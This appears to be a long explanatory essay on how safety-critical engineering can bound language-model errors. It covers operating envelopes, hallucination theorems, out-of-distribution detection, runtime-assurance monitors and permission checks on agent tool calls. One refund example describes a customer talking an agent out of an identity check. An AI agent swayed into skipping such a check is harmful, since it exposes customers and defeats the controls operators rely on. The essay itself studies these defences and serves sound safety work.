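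The guarantee is also an average over many cases. A system with a 10% error rate overall might be wrong 2% of the time on common questions and 40% of the time on rare ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual input. A developer can calibrate separately for known groups, such as questions about different medicines, if each group has enough examples.

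The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the calibration questions. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, which means that the order in which the cases arrive carries no information, so the new case could just as well have been one of the old ones. An airline that calibrates its assistant on questions about baggage has no guarantee for questions about visas. Updating the model can also break the condition, even if the questions stay the same, because the new version will produce different scores and the old threshold will no longer fit. Some variants of the method allow for a change in the mix of questions, but their users must know or estimate how it has changed.

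The standard procedure does not detect such a change. It applies the same threshold, and the operator sees the same promised error rate, whether the assistant answers questions about baggage or visas. To rely on that rate, the developer has to specify which questions it holds for and exclude the rest, which amounts to defining an operating envelope.

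## The view that a general-purpose model has no operating envelope to respect

Some safety engineers think that better training addresses the wrong problem, because a model cannot signal or keep to limits that nobody has defined. Unlike an airline that calibrates its assistant on questions about baggage, the developer of a general-purpose model has not decided what the model is for. People use the same model to write software, check contracts and ask about symptoms.

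### A separate assessment for each use

Heidy Khlaaf sets out this objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She wrote the paper in March 2023 at the security company Trail of Bits and released it as a preprint in June 2026. A risk assessment starts with hazards, or conditions that can lead to harm, and estimates how severe and how likely each one is. Both depend on how the system is used. A wrong number in a prescription could kill someone, but in a school essay it would only lower the mark. A general model has so many uses that Khlaaf calls evaluating its risk "intractable" without an operational design domain (ODD).

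Aviation authorities avoid this problem by approving a particular aircraft design under specific requirements. Khlaaf similarly wants AI developers to assess each intended use separately, even when two uses share a hazard, because the hazard's source and consequences may differ. She considers it unproductive to insist on evaluating a model for every conceivable task first.

Khlaaf also objects to calling a system safe because it does what its developers intended. An automated car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it from crossing a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash. Similarly, a model that reports its confidence accurately does what its developers intended, but whether anyone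 is harmed also depends on what a user does with an answer marked 70% confident.

A model's failure modes are also harder to list. Hardware such as an airspeed probe fails at random, at a rate engineers can measure. Software fails systematically, because the fault lies in the design and stays there until someone changes it. Engineers can look for such faults in a conventional program's code. But Khlaaf points out that the design of a learning system determines how it learns, not what it learns. Engineers therefore can't tell from a language model's code which questions it will get wrong.

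### An operational design domain for a maintenance assistant

Khlaaf's remedy is an ODD with five categories. The table applies them to a hypothetical assistant that answers mechanics' questions about one type of airliner, using its maintenance manual.

| Category | What it covers | The maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use, such as health, law or transport | Routine maintenance of one aircraft type; no decisions on whether an aircraft may fly |
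| Users and agents | Everyone from data labellers to end users, with the exact role of any human reviewer | Licensed mechanics ask; an engineer checks the work against the manual and signs for it |
| Vector | The parts through which a hazard can enter or spread: data, sensors, model, software, interface, updates | An outdated manual; a tablet screen that cuts off a caution; a new version of the model |
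| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, race and others | Mechanics who ask in a second language and may get worse answers |
| Assets | Data, computing equipment, money, staff, physical property | The aircraft and its maintenance records |

The entry for users has to be specific because a "human in the loop" can mean many things. Khlaaf's list of possible roles includes a reviewer who corrects errors and a "warm body" who is merely present.

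An assessor goes through the categories and looks for hazards in their combinations. Suppose the airline flies two variants of the aircraft whose wheel nuts need different torques. A mechanic asks for the torque without naming the variant, and the assistant gives the wrong figure. This error could cause a death, which puts it in severity category 1 on the US military scale that Khlaaf uses. If the assessor expects the error to be occasional, its frequency level is C, which gives a risk index of 1C. The developer could then make the assistant ask for the aircraft's serial number before it gives any torque. If this makes the error remote, the index becomes 1D, and the assessor considers whether further measures are necessary.

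The weak point is the estimate of likelihood, which Khlaaf leaves outside her paper and describes as an open problem for AI systems. Without that estimate, an operational design domain (ODD) gives the developer an orderly list of hazards but no proof that the risk is low. The ODD's entries also differ from an aircraft's limits, because an instrument can measure airspeed but somebody has to interpret the phrase "decisions on whether an aircraft may fly".

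### The jagged frontier

John McDermid and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of York, doubt that tests would show where the assistant works, even with its use defined. They argue that nobody knows where a model's safe capability ends and that success on one task does not predict success on the next, a problem researchers call the jagged frontier.

Test pilots fly an aircraft at selected speeds and weights, and engineers use aerodynamics to predict how it will behave at the values in between. An aircraft that is stable at 250 knots and at 300 knots will normally be stable at 275. Engineers have no comparable theory for predicting whether a language model will answer one question correctly from how it answered others. A model could give the correct torque for fifty fasteners and the wrong one for the next.

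Human intuition about difficulty is a poor substitute. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, cite earlier research on office work which found that the tasks AI could do were not the ones people considered easy. The team, from Google DeepMind, proposes measuring this unevenness by comparing each score with human results:

z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

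Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average of 6.24. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2%. These scores put it in roughly the top 3% of expert humans for mathematics and the bottom 16% of people for visual puzzles.

The proposed index of jaggedness is the standard deviation of these z-scores. It fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, mostly because the newer model got 75% of the puzzles right. The calculation covers only two tasks, so it illustrates the method but doesn't establish a trend. A smoother profile would still not be an operating envelope, because Gemini 3 Pro failed a quarter of the puzzles and its average score doesn't show which ones.

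Sampling works even for a jagged model, so the York argument goes too far if taken literally. If a tester draws 300 questions at random from those that mechanics ask and finds no wrong answers, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate on further questions from the same source is below about 1%. Like the error rate in conformal prediction, this figure is an average for one kind of question, so a developer who wants to use it for a jagged model needs an ODD even more.

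### Facts that appear only once

Theorists have tried to prove that some errors are unavoidable. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) study arbitrary facts that a model could not work out from any rule, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume ideal conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, the documents are independent samples from one source, and the model generates text without a prompt.

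Suppose there are a million documents, and 200,000 of them contain a fact that appears nowhere else. A statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate says that about 20% of new documents from the same source will contain a fact missing from the training set. A model that imitates the source faithfully should therefore produce unseen statements about 20% of the time. But it cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and there are vastly more false ones. Nearly all of that 20% will be false. In general,

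hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections.

The corrections are small if the training set is large and false statements far outnumber true ones. Kalai and Vempala also assume that no unseen statement is much more likely than the others.

Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" in an unusual sense, comparing how often the model produces a statement with how often that statement occurs in natural text. The training methods described earlier instead compare stated confidence with the share of correct answers. A model that says "I don't know" where its source would have named a sandwich is miscalibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, but its stated confidence can still be accurate. The theorem therefore applies to a faithful text predictor and does not rule out reducing the errors through later training. Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding from it that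 hallucination is inevitable.

The bound, like the later argument by Kalai and colleagues, covers only one-off facts. Kalai and Vempala also find no clear statistical reason why a model should make errors about a document it has been given, because a checker could compare the answer with the document and discard mistakes. This applies to the maintenance assistant whenever the manual contains the answer.

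### A truth built to defeat every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a more general claim about every model that a computer can run. In their formal world, each question has exactly one correct answer, given by a computable function. A model learns from example questions and their answers. It hallucinates if, at every stage of training, it still gets at least one question wrong.

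The proof uses diagonalization, a method from set theory. It numbers all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and numbers all possible questions too. It then defines the truth so that the correct answer to each question differs from the answer of the model with the same number, which makes every model wrong at least once. To produce infinitely many errors, it makes the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all models up to and including that number. The correct answer to question 10, for example, differs from the answers of models 0 to 10. Model 3 is then wrong on question 3 and every question after it.

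Xu and colleagues constructed this truth solely to contradict the models. They did not show that aircraft maintenance, or any other subject, works that way. The same argument applies to the software in an autopilot, since any program that always returns an answer fails to reproduce some function. Authorities can still certify the autopilot because it only has to compute a few particular functions. Xu and colleagues limit their main conclusion to models that people use as general problem solvers. The theorem is therefore consistent with Khlaaf's view of the unlimited job, but it does not settle the question for a limited one.

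Their list of tasks too hard for existing models is more useful in practice. One task is to write out every string of a given length using only two given letters. There are 1,048,576 such strings of 20 letters, and each additional letter doubles the number, so any model whose computing time grows more slowly than that must eventually fail. A developer can anticipate a limit like this and write it into an ODD.

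"Infinitely many" errors can be extremely rare. There are infinitely many possible questions longer than a million words, for example, but hardly anyone asks one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem by constructing a single truth on which every model makes infinitely many errors, but as its title states, those errors can still be made statistically negligible. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the diagonal argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". If "pervasive" means frequent, that doesn't follow, because the proof doesn't account for which questions people ask.

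### Whether a detector can learn the boundary

A developer might hope to avoid writing a detailed ODD by training a detector on suitable questions and having it flag everything unfamiliar, an approach called out-of-distribution detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) and a longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang, Li and colleagues ask when this can work. Their detector trains only on familiar examples, but in use it receives a mixture of familiar inputs and inputs from an unknown source. Detection is learnable if a single training method approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows, for every pair of familiar and unknown sources under consideration.

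They prove that this is impossible without restrictions on the two sources, because both might produce the same input. The best label for that input depends on how many unfamiliar inputs will arrive, and the training examples contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues show that even without the overlap, detection can be unlearnable if the detector has limited flexibility, as ordinary neural networks do, and can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar. They also prove that detection is learnable in some cases, such as when the familiar data can come from only a finite number of sources and, for each source, a single classifier does nearly as well as possible on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They advise designing different detectors for different situations rather than expecting one to work everywhere.

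Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, explain why a detector can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs come from separate sources. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between the two. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are always more than some distance τ apart, the detector can accept any input within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and with enough examples it will accept nearly all the familiar ones. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size, the developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.

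Both groups study detectors in general, not language models specifically. Unfamiliar questions are also not always the ones a model gets wrong, since it can fail on a routine question and succeed on a strange one. A developer can train a detector on unfamiliar examples as well as familiar ones. The airline could write several thousand out-of-scope questions for the training, although it could not foresee every kind.

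### Declining to answer

Abstention is the obvious reply to the theorems about hallucination. Kalai and Vempala's argument relies on the model imitating how often facts occur in text, and a model that abstains stops doing this. Xu and colleagues also accept that a model never hallucinates if it never answers a question outside its training data, but they say that a model that answers even some of these questions will be wrong in some formal world. They add that their theorem does not apply when the model gets information about the truth from another source, such as a database or a search engine.

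The database and calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe meet these terms, and so would an assistant that answers only when it can quote the relevant line of the manual. The limits that Fang and colleagues found apply if the system must learn what is unfamiliar, but not if an engineer has listed the documents it may answer from. In that case, the engineer has defined the boundary, as Khlaaf asks. Abstention is therefore a reply to the claim that errors are unavoidable, but not to Khlaaf's objection.

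### A model trained for one job

Khlaaf objects to general-purpose models, so another reply is to build a specialised one. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Mini-Enedina to calculate how shafts bend and wear under load. It has 37.5 million parameters, very few by current standards. They trained it only on 60,000 problems in Portuguese with worked solutions, which a conventional program generated and checked.

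The model's outputs for 6,000 new problems from the same generator all passed the automatic checks of structure and numbers. Its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next token, was about 1.08, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers note that much of this text is standard program code, which is easy to predict. The model also failed to end its output correctly on 15% of the hardest problems. No engineer reviewed the results. The researchers also did not compare the model with a general model trained further on the same problems, so it is unclear how much the narrow training contributed.

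Mini-Enedina's behaviour outside its domain is more relevant. Leitão Filho and colleagues want such a model to recognise when it isn't competent to answer, and to refuse. When they asked it about history, literature and general physics, it repeated tokens and produced incoherent text. They concede that this isn't a refusal but argue that a user would notice it immediately. Incoherent text is a cruder signal than an autopilot's disconnect warning, but it is still better than a fluent wrong answer.

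But those questions were far from the boundary. Mini-Enedina's domain excludes nonlinear materials, and a question about a shaft made of one may look almost the same as a training problem. The model could easily respond with a well-formed but wrong calculation. Leitão Filho and colleagues report no tests of such questions. They acknowledge that the edges of a domain are often fuzzy and that defining a formal boundary for their model is still an open engineering problem.

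### Questions near the boundary

The invented maintenance assistant has the same difficulty. A question about wheel nut torque is in scope and a request for a poem is out, but other questions are harder to classify, such as "The sealant in the manual is out of stock, can I use this one instead?" The question concerns a routine task on the right aircraft, but the manual doesn't answer it, and approving a substitute is an engineering decision. A mechanic could also ask for the brake wear limit, then ask whether the aircraft can make two more flights beyond it. These two requests share most of their words, so a detector that measures similarity may fail to separate them.

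Sometimes the wording contains no clue. Suppose the airline has modified the landing gear on three of its aircraft, and the standard torque no longer applies to them. A mechanic working on a modified aircraft types the same question as a colleague working on an unmodified one. This is the overlap that Fang and colleagues describe, and no detector that receives only the question can distinguish the two cases, however well it is trained.

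A deployed assistant can have an ODD even if the boundaries are fuzzy. The FAA acknowledges that sorting the conditions an autopilot may meet is also somewhat subjective. But fuzzy boundaries make a written description insufficient, so the developer must also provide a way to tell which side of the boundary a request is on. For the sealant, the developer can add a rule that sends every request for a substitute to an engineer, although mechanics may phrase such requests in ways the rule misses. For the landing gear, the assistant can ask for the aircraft's serial number, which serves as an additional sensor. A few lines of conventional code can then check the number against a list of modified aircraft and block the answer if the aircraft is listed, regardless of what the model has learned.

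## The view that the boundary must be enforced outside the model

Engineers who hold the third view want safeguards like the serial-number check around every safety-critical use of a language model. They treat the model as untrusted, however well its developers have trained it, and place a component between the model and the world. This component is simple enough to verify and can overrule the model. Control engineers have worked on this idea since the 1990s, with software unrelated to language.

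### Simple programs that guard complex ones

The computer scientist Lui Sha calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with the task of sorting a list. Bubble sort is slow, but the program is short enough to prove correct. A faster program may be too complicated for a proof. Sha's design lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item. A verified checker then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the system uses bubble sort instead. The final list may arrive late, but it is always correct, even if the fast program is full of errors.

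This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. In flight control, though, often nobody can say whether a command is correct, so Sha's Simplex architecture tests a weaker property. A monitor predicts the state the command would lead to. If a simple, trusted controller could still keep the aircraft stable from there, the command goes through. Otherwise the monitor rejects it and the trusted controller takes over. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal control software is complex and optimised for the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses methods from the Boeing 747 with more than 25 years of service. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

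The untrusted component can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned "altitude" and then "pull up", and the student's instructor shouted over the radio. The unconscious student could not respond to either. A system installed less than two years earlier then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

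### The parts of a runtime assurance system

Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, because the safeguard works while the system is running and doesn't rely only on checks of the design beforehand. ASTM, a standards organisation, published a standard on it for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) divides the system into five parts:

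1. The complex function does the actual job. It can be any hardware or software that has not gone through the accepted aerospace assurance process, including machine learning.
2. The input manager checks incoming data for consistency before the other safeguards use it.
3. The safety monitor, a runtime monitor in the terms used here, watches the complex function, the aircraft or both, and compares their behaviour with a trigger threshold.
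4. The switch passes on the output of either the complex function or a fallback, as the monitor directs.
5. The recovery function is the trusted fallback. It might level the wings, for example, or land the aircraft.

Engineers have to verify every part except the complex function. According to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues whose contributors include FAA and Boeing staff, the designer first determines what level of assurance the complex function would need if it had no safeguards. The monitor, switch and fallback must then meet that level, even if it is level A, the most demanding.

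The designer must also establish what Nagarajan and colleagues call coverage, which means that every point in the intended range of operation has a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must develop it or prohibit operation there. The operating envelope therefore depends on what the monitor and fallback can handle. This partly answers Khlaaf's objection, because nobody needs to find the limits of the complex function itself, but somebody still has to describe the job it is meant to do.

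One appendix to the standard covers a machine-learning autopilot that continues to learn in flight. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the monitor hands control to a conventional fallback. The pilot is a second fallback and can disengage the system or take the controls. According to slides from Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture prevents this from affecting safety.

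One aim of the ASTM standard for runtime assurance is to let designers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. That would be useful for language models, which developers replace frequently. A conformal threshold, by contrast, can lose its guarantee with each new version of the model. But the standard only proposes a route to certification, and ASTM acknowledges that when it wrote the text, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with such functions. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that designers who use a monitor still need some confidence in the component it guards.

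### A margin for the switch

A monitor that waits until the system breaks a safety rule is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to guard a smaller set of states, those from which the fallback can still succeed. For a car at distance d from a wall, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, the highest safe speed is

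v = √(2ad).

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The switch also takes time. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard counts the delays in processing sensor data, in the monitor's decision and before the fallback starts to act. If these add up to half a second, the car travels another 10 metres before it begins to brake.

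Even 35 metres is not enough, because the untrusted controller is still driving during that half second, and a cautious designer has to assume it does the worst thing possible. If it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, the car reaches 21.5 metres per second and covers 10.4 metres in that time, then needs another 28.9 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore trigger at about 39 metres, plus a buffer for measurement errors.

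If the margin is wide, the monitor will sometimes override a controller that was about to brake anyway, which is the equivalent of a nuisance alert. Control might also switch back and forth near the threshold, so designers can keep the fallback in control until the system is well inside the safe region. Hobbs and colleagues describe a gentler alternative, a filter that alters each command only as much as safety requires. Both approaches need quantities that sensors can measure, such as distance and speed, and a reliable formula for how they change.

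### The hierarchy of controls

A runtime monitor is only one way to deal with a hazard. Safety engineers rank the options in a hierarchy of controls, from the most to the least reliable. The version familiar from workplace safety has five levels, applied here to the maintenance assistant:

| Level | General meaning | The maintenance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Remove the hazard | Don't use a language model for torque values |
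| Substitution | Replace it with something less dangerous | Use a search tool that shows the page of the manual |
| Engineering controls | Build a barrier that works whatever people do | Block the answer if the serial number is on the list of modified aircraft |
| Administrative controls | Set rules, training and warnings for people | Require an engineer to check the work and sign for it |
| Personal protective equipment | Limit the harm to the person exposed | No close equivalent |

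Runtime assurance belongs to the third level. An uncertainty signal that only warns a mechanic belongs to the fourth, because the mechanic still has to notice it and act. If a program uses the signal to withhold the answer, the signal moves up to the third level.

McDermid and colleagues, who apply a five-level hierarchy to AI, give one example in which an engineering control works well and one in which it doesn't. The first is a drone. Its speed and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) can be measured, and both have known limits beyond which the wing stalls or the structure is at risk. Conventional software can therefore limit the commands from an AI controller regardless of how the controller produced them.

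The second example is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where a model may recommend the wrong treatment. Hospitals can measure a great deal about a patient, but blood pressure and laboratory results show how the patient has already responded. A monitor that watches them would detect the harm too late for a fallback to prevent it.

A designer who cannot build a barrier at the third level must either move up the hierarchy and not use the model for that decision, or move down and rely on a doctor to catch the error.

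### Rules for a language model's outputs and actions

A language model has no angle of attack to limit, but a developer can restrict what its output can do. The simplest method is a fixed output format. At each step, a conventional program removes the tokens that would break the format, and the model chooses among the rest. For example, a developer could restrict the maintenance assistant to section numbers from the manual and have the program display the selected section word for word. The assistant could still choose the wrong section, but it could not invent a torque value.

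Formats matter more when the model is part of an agent, a program that lets a model act through tools such as a booking system or a database. For each action, the model generates a tool call, a short structured text containing the tool's name and the details of the action. The call has no effect until another program carries it out, and that program can first check it against a list of permissions.

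An airline might let an AI agent issue refunds of up to €500, but only after an identity check. When the model requests a refund of €300, a program outside the model searches its own log for a completed identity check on that customer. If there is none, it refuses the refund. The program doesn't read the conversation, so it refuses even if the customer's messages have led the model to treat the check as unnecessary.

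The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) reviews several systems of this kind. AgentSpec provides a small language in which developers write such rules. With agents that run code, it prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases. Agent-C handles rules about the order of events, such as requiring an identity check before a refund. It translates them into formal logic and enforces them with an automated solver. In tests on retail and airline tasks, its agents never broke a rule. ShieldAgent extracts the rules from written policies with a recall of 90.1%, so it missed about one rule in ten.

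Perfect conformance is a strong result, but it covers only the written rules. The airline agent could verify a customer's identity, stay below €500 and still refund the wrong flight. A rule can prevent a harm only if a program can detect that harm.

### A dose ceiling

Sha's medical example is a morphine pump that patients operate after surgery, pressing a button for another dose when the pain is severe. The drug can kill, and nobody can verify the behavior of a patient in pain, but the system as a whole still has to be safe. The same reasoning applies if a hospital lets a language model request the doses.

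Suppose the limits for a particular patient are 4 mg in a single dose and 10 mg in any four hours. The pump has given 8 mg in the past four hours, and the model requests 3 mg. The pump's software calculates

permitted dose = min(request, single limit, four-hour limit − amount given) = min(3, 4, 10 − 8) = 2 mg.

It can deliver 2 mg, or deliver nothing and call a nurse. The result is the same if the model misplaces a decimal point and requests 300 mg. The calculation takes one line of code, so engineers can test it exhaustively, and it works the same way for any model the hospital installs later.

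The rule depends on conditions outside that line. The pump has to count the doses itself, because if the model kept the record, a single error could corrupt both the request and the check. A nurse must also have loaded the right concentration of the drug. The rule only excludes doses above a set number, so it does not ensure that a dose is appropriate. A frail patient may be harmed by less than 2 mg, although a pharmacist can set lower limits for known risks.

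The pump also needs a safe fallback. Withholding a painkiller leaves the patient in pain but is usually safer than an overdose. But in sepsis, doctors may be giving a drug to keep the patient's blood pressure from collapsing, so stopping it could be fatal. The pump would then need a different fallback, perhaps the last rate a doctor set, though that rate may no longer suit the patient.

### A plausible wrong diagnosis

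Suppose a man describes chest pain, and the model replies that he has acid reflux and recommends an antacid, when he is actually having a heart attack. The reply satisfies every rule because it has the correct format, the diagnosis is on the list of recognised conditions, and the antacid dose is below its limit.

To reject the reply, a monitor would have to detect that the diagnosis is wrong, and the hospital was using the model to find the diagnosis. Sha's checker could verify a sorted list without sorting it, but there is no comparable shortcut for checking a diagnosis. The Simplex test doesn't help either, because it allows a doubtful command if the aircraft can recover afterwards, and a patient who goes home with an antacid may not come back in time.

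Defenders of external enforcement would reply that the hospital should restrict what the system can do, not what it can diagnose. A rule could prevent the system from discharging anyone with chest pain until the record contains a heart tracing and a blood test. A conventional program can check for both, and the rule would protect this patient whatever the model's diagnosis. This is a good answer for hazards that doctors already know about, but it doesn't cover unusual cases for which nobody wrote a rule.

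It also assumes that the program can recognise chest pain. The program can do this if a nurse ticks a box, but if the patient types "a tight feeling under my ribs since lunch", something has to interpret the sentence, and the obvious tool for that is another language model.

### A second language model as the checker

Developers often use one language model to review the output of another. This can catch many errors, but the calculation depends on whether the two models make the same ones. Suppose the first model is wrong in 5% of cases and the checker misses one error in ten. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the kind of error, then

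0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

of all cases are undetected errors. Now suppose that half of the first model's errors come from a misconception that the checker shares. It accepts all of these and misses one in ten of the others, so the share of undetected errors is

0.025 + 0.025 × 0.10 = 2.75%,

more than five times as high. A misconception that defeats both models is a common-mode failure. Tests of each model alone wouldn't reveal it, because the first model's error rate is 5% in both scenarios. Testers have to count the errors that get past the pair.

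The two models are likely to share errors. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the leading language models share much of their training data, so using models from two different companies makes them only partly independent. Both models also read the same text, so a misleading description from the patient may mislead them both. A detector that reads the model's internal state is less exposed to the wording of the answer, but it is still a learned component that somebody would have to verify.

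The ASTM standard suggests that such a checker is a second complex function rather than a safety monitor, because a safety monitor needs the level of assurance the job requires and a language model doesn't have it. A designer can still use the checker to reduce errors, but the safety argument can't depend on it.

### Three layers for an agent

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check, even a well-designed one, is enough for an agent, because the facts it needs become available at different times. In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water if they need it, and not disturb anyone's rest. A language model turns this request into a plan, which must then pass three layers of checks.

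Before the robot moves, the user layer checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. It rejects the plan if, for example, it leaves out the water or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. The operational layer uses sensor data to check whether current conditions are within the ODD. It removes the visit to Room 15, which is closed for a medical procedure, and sets a speed limit for the dim corridor to Room 12. The functional layer runs continuously while the robot is moving. It stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor and limits the arm's force when the robot hands over a glass.

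An "assume-guarantee" contract connects the layers. Each layer assumes something about what it receives and guarantees something about what it passes on. The user layer guarantees a plan that visits only authorised rooms, and the operational layer assumes this. If a lower layer runs into trouble, such as furniture blocking the way in Room 18, it reports upwards and the system can make a new plan.

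The argument about timing is convincing, because a filter that reads only the plan has no information about whether a room has closed or someone will step into the corridor. The paper also cites a benchmark on which none of sixteen agents had a safety score above 60%. The agents scored 68.4% for the safety of what they wrote and 30.4% for the safety of what they did. Bensalem and colleagues call this result consistent with their argument but not proof of it. It could also reflect weak models or poor filters.

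The guarantees are probabilities. The system is safe only if all three layers do their part, so

P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both).

Multiplying illustrative values of 98%, 99% and 99.5% gives about 96.5%, or one failure in roughly 29 jobs. If the second value is really 95%, the result drops to 92.6%. By comparison, Hobbs and colleagues cite a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for the most serious failures in commercial aviation.

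Shared faults affect the three layers differently from how they affect a checker. Each layer guarantees a different property, and a job fails if any of these properties is violated. If one fault in a common language model makes several layers fail on the same job, that still counts as one failed job. Bensalem and colleagues therefore conclude that such overlaps make their simplest bounds too pessimistic but not invalid. The arithmetic is correct, but the earlier problem remains. If the user layer relies on a language model to find mistakes in another model's plan, misconceptions shared by the two models lower the first number, 98% in the example, and the developer has to measure by how much.

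Nobody yet has a sound way to measure these probabilities for language model agents. Standard statistical methods assume independent trials, but each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones. Replacing the language model also means estimating the probabilities again, so the upgrade advantage of the ASTM design applies only to layers whose guarantees don't depend on that model. The functional layer can come close to such independence if, as Bensalem and colleagues suggest, it is based on a physical model of the robot's motion that shares nothing with the language model.

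An assistant that only produces text, however, has no arm or wheels. In the case of the man with chest pain, the functional layer has little to measure, so enforcement depends almost entirely on the user layer. Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal intentions and policies into checkable rules as an open problem for that layer.

### No distance between meanings

A safety margin requires a way to measure how close a system is to its limit. If an aircraft stalls at 120 knots, it is closer to stalling at 140 knots than at 180, and a monitor can be set to trigger before it slows to 120. Text has no such scale. "Take this with your blood thinner" and "Don't take this with your blood thinner" differ by one word, while two pieces of safe advice may have no words in common. Programs can calculate how similar two texts are, but a safe answer and a fatal one can score as nearly identical.

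Bensalem and colleagues run into this problem when they try to make their contracts more tolerant, so that a guarantee weakens gradually as conditions drift from its assumptions, much as a speed limit might become stricter when the light fades. This requires a measure of distance between behaviours. Engineers have one for time and physical signals, but they say none exists yet for the meanings language models handle. Existing methods can certify that an answer is stable when a few tokens change, which is different from being stable when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.

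Defenders of external enforcement can accept this, because their method requires a boundary around consequences, not meaning. Alexander (2026), in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens*, recommends building a wider system around the model to compensate for its errors, and says this may be more like developing custom software than using a purchased program. Bellay, Balint and colleagues, at the research organisation Battelle, also propose focusing on the whole system instead of the individual agent, and compare this with the way safety practices allow for human error. A bank, for instance, can require a second signature on a large transfer without knowing what the clerk is thinking.

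External enforcement works best when the model's output leads to an action that a program can block, such as a refund or a dose, and worst when the text itself does harm because a person reads and believes it. Alexander considers it potentially extremely dangerous to let generative AI directly control safety-critical behaviour, including treatment decisions, because it has almost none of the usual guarantees. He expects the necessary research and standards to take a long time. Until then, under the coverage rule in the ASTM standard, the designer has to exclude diagnosis from what a chatbot may do if no monitor can detect a wrong diagnosis.

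## The view that the autopilot is the wrong standard

If the coverage rule in the ASTM standard applied to people, it would also stop doctors from diagnosing patients. Hospitals accept the risk of a wrong diagnosis because medical boards have examined the doctors and senior colleagues supervised them before they worked alone.

People who reject the autopilot comparison can cite cases like this. They can also argue that certified automation handles its limits less well than the regulations suggest, or that the real lesson from aviation is how it divides work between pilots and machines.

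### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best evidence against certified automation. Two of these new airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept pushing the nose down because of a false sensor reading. MCAS is not part of the autopilot and works only while a pilot is flying by hand, but the FAA certified it under the same body of rules.

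Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than its predecessor had and mounted them higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack, this made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail, to lower the nose. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes Indonesia's investigators, who listed this reliance on a single sensor among nine factors that contributed to the first crash.

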